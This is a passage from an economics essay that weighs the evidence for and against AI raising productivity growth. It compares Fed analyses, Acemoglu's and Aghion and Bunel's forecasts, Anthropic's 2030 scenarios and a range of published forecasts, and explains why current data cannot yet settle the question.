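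If AI had caused the pickup in productivity growth, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Li tests this by comparing each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution before the pandemic. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. The contribution from professional services rose more than those of other industries, but the contributions from the other three did not increase.

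Newer data look somewhat better for the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker rose 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers but accounts for roughly 7 percent of output, because each worker produces about four times the American average. Six extra points of productivity growth in the sector would add about 0.4 points nationally.

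That is an upper limit on what AI contributed through this sector, because some of the increase surely has other causes. Data centres employ few people and contain many expensive chips, so building more of them raises output per worker even if the technology stays the same. The St. Louis Fed says only that an early effect of AI is possible.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that labour productivity had grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. He thinks AI may have contributed half a percentage point in total, or less than a tenth of a point a year. But he expects growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, and rejects Silicon Valley forecasts of 10 percent.

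Furman's reasoning depends on differences between firms. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use AI well and become much more productive. Most have not seriously tried. Others are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI and have not yet seen results. If the other firms catch up with the first group, productivity could rise a good deal without any further improvement in AI. The same article quotes the economist Ilian Mihov, who finds that TFP did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025 and that it fell in 2026. He and Furman can both be right, since Furman's forecast is about firms that have yet to benefit.

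Frey is more doubtful because people have to check what AI produces. A firm gains only the time it saves on a draft minus the time it spends checking it. He cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14 percent more productive, and a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI. The trial tested tools from early 2025, which are now badly out of date, and computers can increasingly check software and mathematics. His argument is stronger for law and medicine, where somebody has to take responsibility for a mistake.

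In November 2026, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly compared AI with electrification and the internet using a ten-year average of productivity growth, and found that AI's effect did not yet look as large (*Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*, 2026). This result was almost inevitable, because ChatGPT was only four years old and at least six of the ten years in the average came before it.

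### One formula, two forecasts

Forecasts differ even more than readings of the past. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted about 0.7 points. They used the same formula:

**TFP gain = share of the economy AI could affect × share of that work worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of the cost**

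The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the numbers each of them used.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of that work worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

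Acemoglu's first two numbers imply that firms will use AI for only 4.6 percent of all work within ten years. Differences in these two numbers explain most of the tenfold gap. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent for the first number and kept the rest, he would have forecast 0.2 points a year. If he had also used their second number, his forecast would have been 0.43 points.

Acemoglu took his first two numbers from studies published in 2023 and 2024. AI can do far more now, so his 20 percent looks too low. His 23 percent is harder to dismiss, because it depends on whether firms find AI worth paying for, and most still make little use of it.

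The formula works only for fairly small changes, because it values each saving at the task's current share of the economy. If AI did all human work at no cost, the formula would give a total gain equal to labour's share of the economy, 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year over ten years. No choice of inputs can make the formula predict explosive growth, so a low forecast from it is not evidence against explosive growth.

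Acemoglu's forecast also leaves out faster research. If AI made every scientist a third more productive, TFP growth would at first rise by about 0.3 percentage points a year, more than four times the increase he forecasts. His method is reasonable for estimating what happens when firms use AI in existing work, but it can't show whether AI will offset falling research productivity.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

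*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models the American economy up to 2030 and includes research in the model. It uses inputs similar to Acemoglu's and sets σ at 0.5, so scarce human work still limits output. It compares each scenario with an economy that has no AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
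| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

GDP rises more than twice as much as total factor productivity in every scenario, mainly because firms respond to better technology by investing in more capital. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is growing by 15 percent a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed.

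Hardly any of this growth comes from faster research, which adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. In the model, physical tasks still hold research back and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call the result a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Korinek also helped build the model in which growth can explode once AI does 13 percent of the work. The two models' results differ so much because they make different assumptions about weak links and feedback.

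The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues assign them no probabilities. They asked 10,980 American adults how capable and widespread they expected AI to become, and the median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario. This is useful evidence of public opinion, but the public has no special insight into what AI will do by 2030.

### Forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points

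*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts by economists and institutions, with the assumptions behind them. The lowest is Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year, and the highest is 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE model. Some of the spread comes from mixing different measures. GATE's 30 percent is the total growth rate of the world economy rather than the amount AI adds, so a fairer figure would be about 27 points. The next table makes the same correction to the forecast by Korinek and Suh.

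| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | Firms use AI for 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | Only 23% of exposed tasks are ever worth automating |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | AI cuts the cost of a task by 30% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | Office work becomes 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
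| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | about 16 | Machines can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | about 27 | AI can do most work within 20 years |

The OECD's range and Acemoglu's figure are for TFP, while Goldman Sachs's forecast is for labour productivity. Aghion and Bunel estimate that each point of TFP growth eventually leads to about 1.5 points of labour productivity growth, so these forecasts are slightly closer together than they look.

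The forecasts fall into two groups, with nothing between 2.8 and about 16 points. Economists in the lower group start from a list of tasks that AI can help with and estimate the savings. Those in the upper group assume that machines will eventually do nearly everything. Choosing between the groups is mostly a judgement about AI, and economic data from before 2023 help little with it.

Leaders of AI companies tend to predict growth rates that fall in the gap between the groups. Dario Amodei, for instance, forecasts growth of 10 to 15 percent, which would add roughly 8 to 13 percentage points. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches the same range, but only by assuming that AI spreads through half of all tasks within a few years.

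People who build a model don't always expect its central result to come true. The GATE paper's lead author, Ege Erdil, says he does not personally predict average American growth of 30 percent over the next ten years. Very few of the lower forecasts explicitly include faster research. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek add a percentage point for it, more than a third of their total, but that point is an assumption.

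### Why the data can't yet settle the question

Growth of 2 percent a year is consistent with AI having no effect or with AI offsetting a slowdown, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without AI. The increase in productivity growth since 2023 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Even if most of its causes predate generative AI, the increase might have faded by now without AI.

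Any offset would also be small so far. Suppose β is 3.1, TFP was growing by 1 percent a year, and growth in human research effort dropped to 1 percent a year at the end of 2022. Four years later, TFP growth without AI would be about 0.92 percent, so AI that fully offset the decline would be adding less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. The contribution needed to offset the decline would rise over several decades as growth without AI fell towards 0.3 percent.

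Annual figures vary far too much to reveal an effect of that size. Economists often treat a change as real once it exceeds two standard errors, where the standard error is the yearly variation divided by the square root of the number of years. If the variation is independent from year to year, a lasting rise in growth becomes clear after:

**years needed = (2 × yearly variation ÷ rise in growth)²**

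The table shows the result for two amounts of yearly variation in TFP growth, measured as a standard deviation.

| Lasting rise in TFP growth | Variation of 1 point | Variation of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 400 years | 900 years |
| 0.5 points | 16 years | 36 years |
| 1 point | 4 years | 9 years |
| 3 points | 1 year | 1 year |

Both amounts are illustrative. The last four quarters of the San Francisco Fed's adjusted series suggest a yearly variation of about 1.1 points, but four quarters are too few for a good estimate. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that economists know the old growth rate exactly. If they estimated it from the 18 years from 2005 through 2022, detecting a 1-point rise would take 18 years instead of nine.

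Explosive growth would therefore show up in the statistics within a year or two of starting, and it clearly hasn't started. A slow rise in the growth rate, such as the half a percentage point by 2075 that Jones and Tonetti simulate, could take decades to confirm. The view that ideas were never the constraint predicts many inventions and little growth, which is roughly what has happened in 2026. But firms take years to adopt any new technology, so the other three views predict much the same for now.

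The lack of explosive growth today is weak evidence about growth over the next few years. In Anthropic's model, almost all the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027, so even an economist with perfect data for 2026 could not tell which one the economy was following.

More sophisticated statistics help only a little. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of high and low growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent chance that a period of high growth has begun based on labour productivity, and a 21 percent chance based on TFP. Adjusted TFP then fell in the first two quarters of 2026, so the TFP-based estimate would probably be lower today.

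The same model would also have given an uncertain answer in 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, says spotting such a change as it happens is "extraordinarily difficult" (Reuters, *Fed's Williams*, 2026). He adds that a permanent increase in productivity growth at first looks much like a temporary one, because people are slow to change their expectations.

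Comparisons between industries, like Li's, avoid some of these problems because industries that use little AI give a rough idea of what would have happened without it. But these comparisons miss any gain that spreads to the whole economy. If AI led to a better battery that every industry could use, the comparison would not show the benefit.

### What GDP leaves out

AI could also make people better off in ways that GDP doesn't count. Someone who asks a free chatbot to explain a contract instead of paying a lawyer $300 gets the help she wanted, but GDP is $300 lower than if she had hired the lawyer. Korinek and colleagues leave such home uses out of their scenarios for this reason.

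Health is probably the largest omission. A cheap pill that adds five years to a patient's life raises GDP only by its price and the value of any extra work the patient does. If it replaces an expensive operation, GDP may even fall. Medical research could therefore become much more productive in years of life saved, the measure Bloom and colleagues use, without any visible change in TFP.

Improvements in product quality are also hard to measure. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. If a program costs 10 percent more and is 10 percent more useful, the firm has produced more. But if statisticians count the whole price increase as inflation, they will record no growth.

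GDP left out most of the value of earlier advances such as antibiotics and free web searches, so the official figures hide an acceleration only if the missing part is growing faster than it used to. It may well be, since so many people now use AI without paying for it. But benefits that nobody pays for bring in no revenue to spend on chips or research, so they add little to the economic feedback loop that could make growth explosive.
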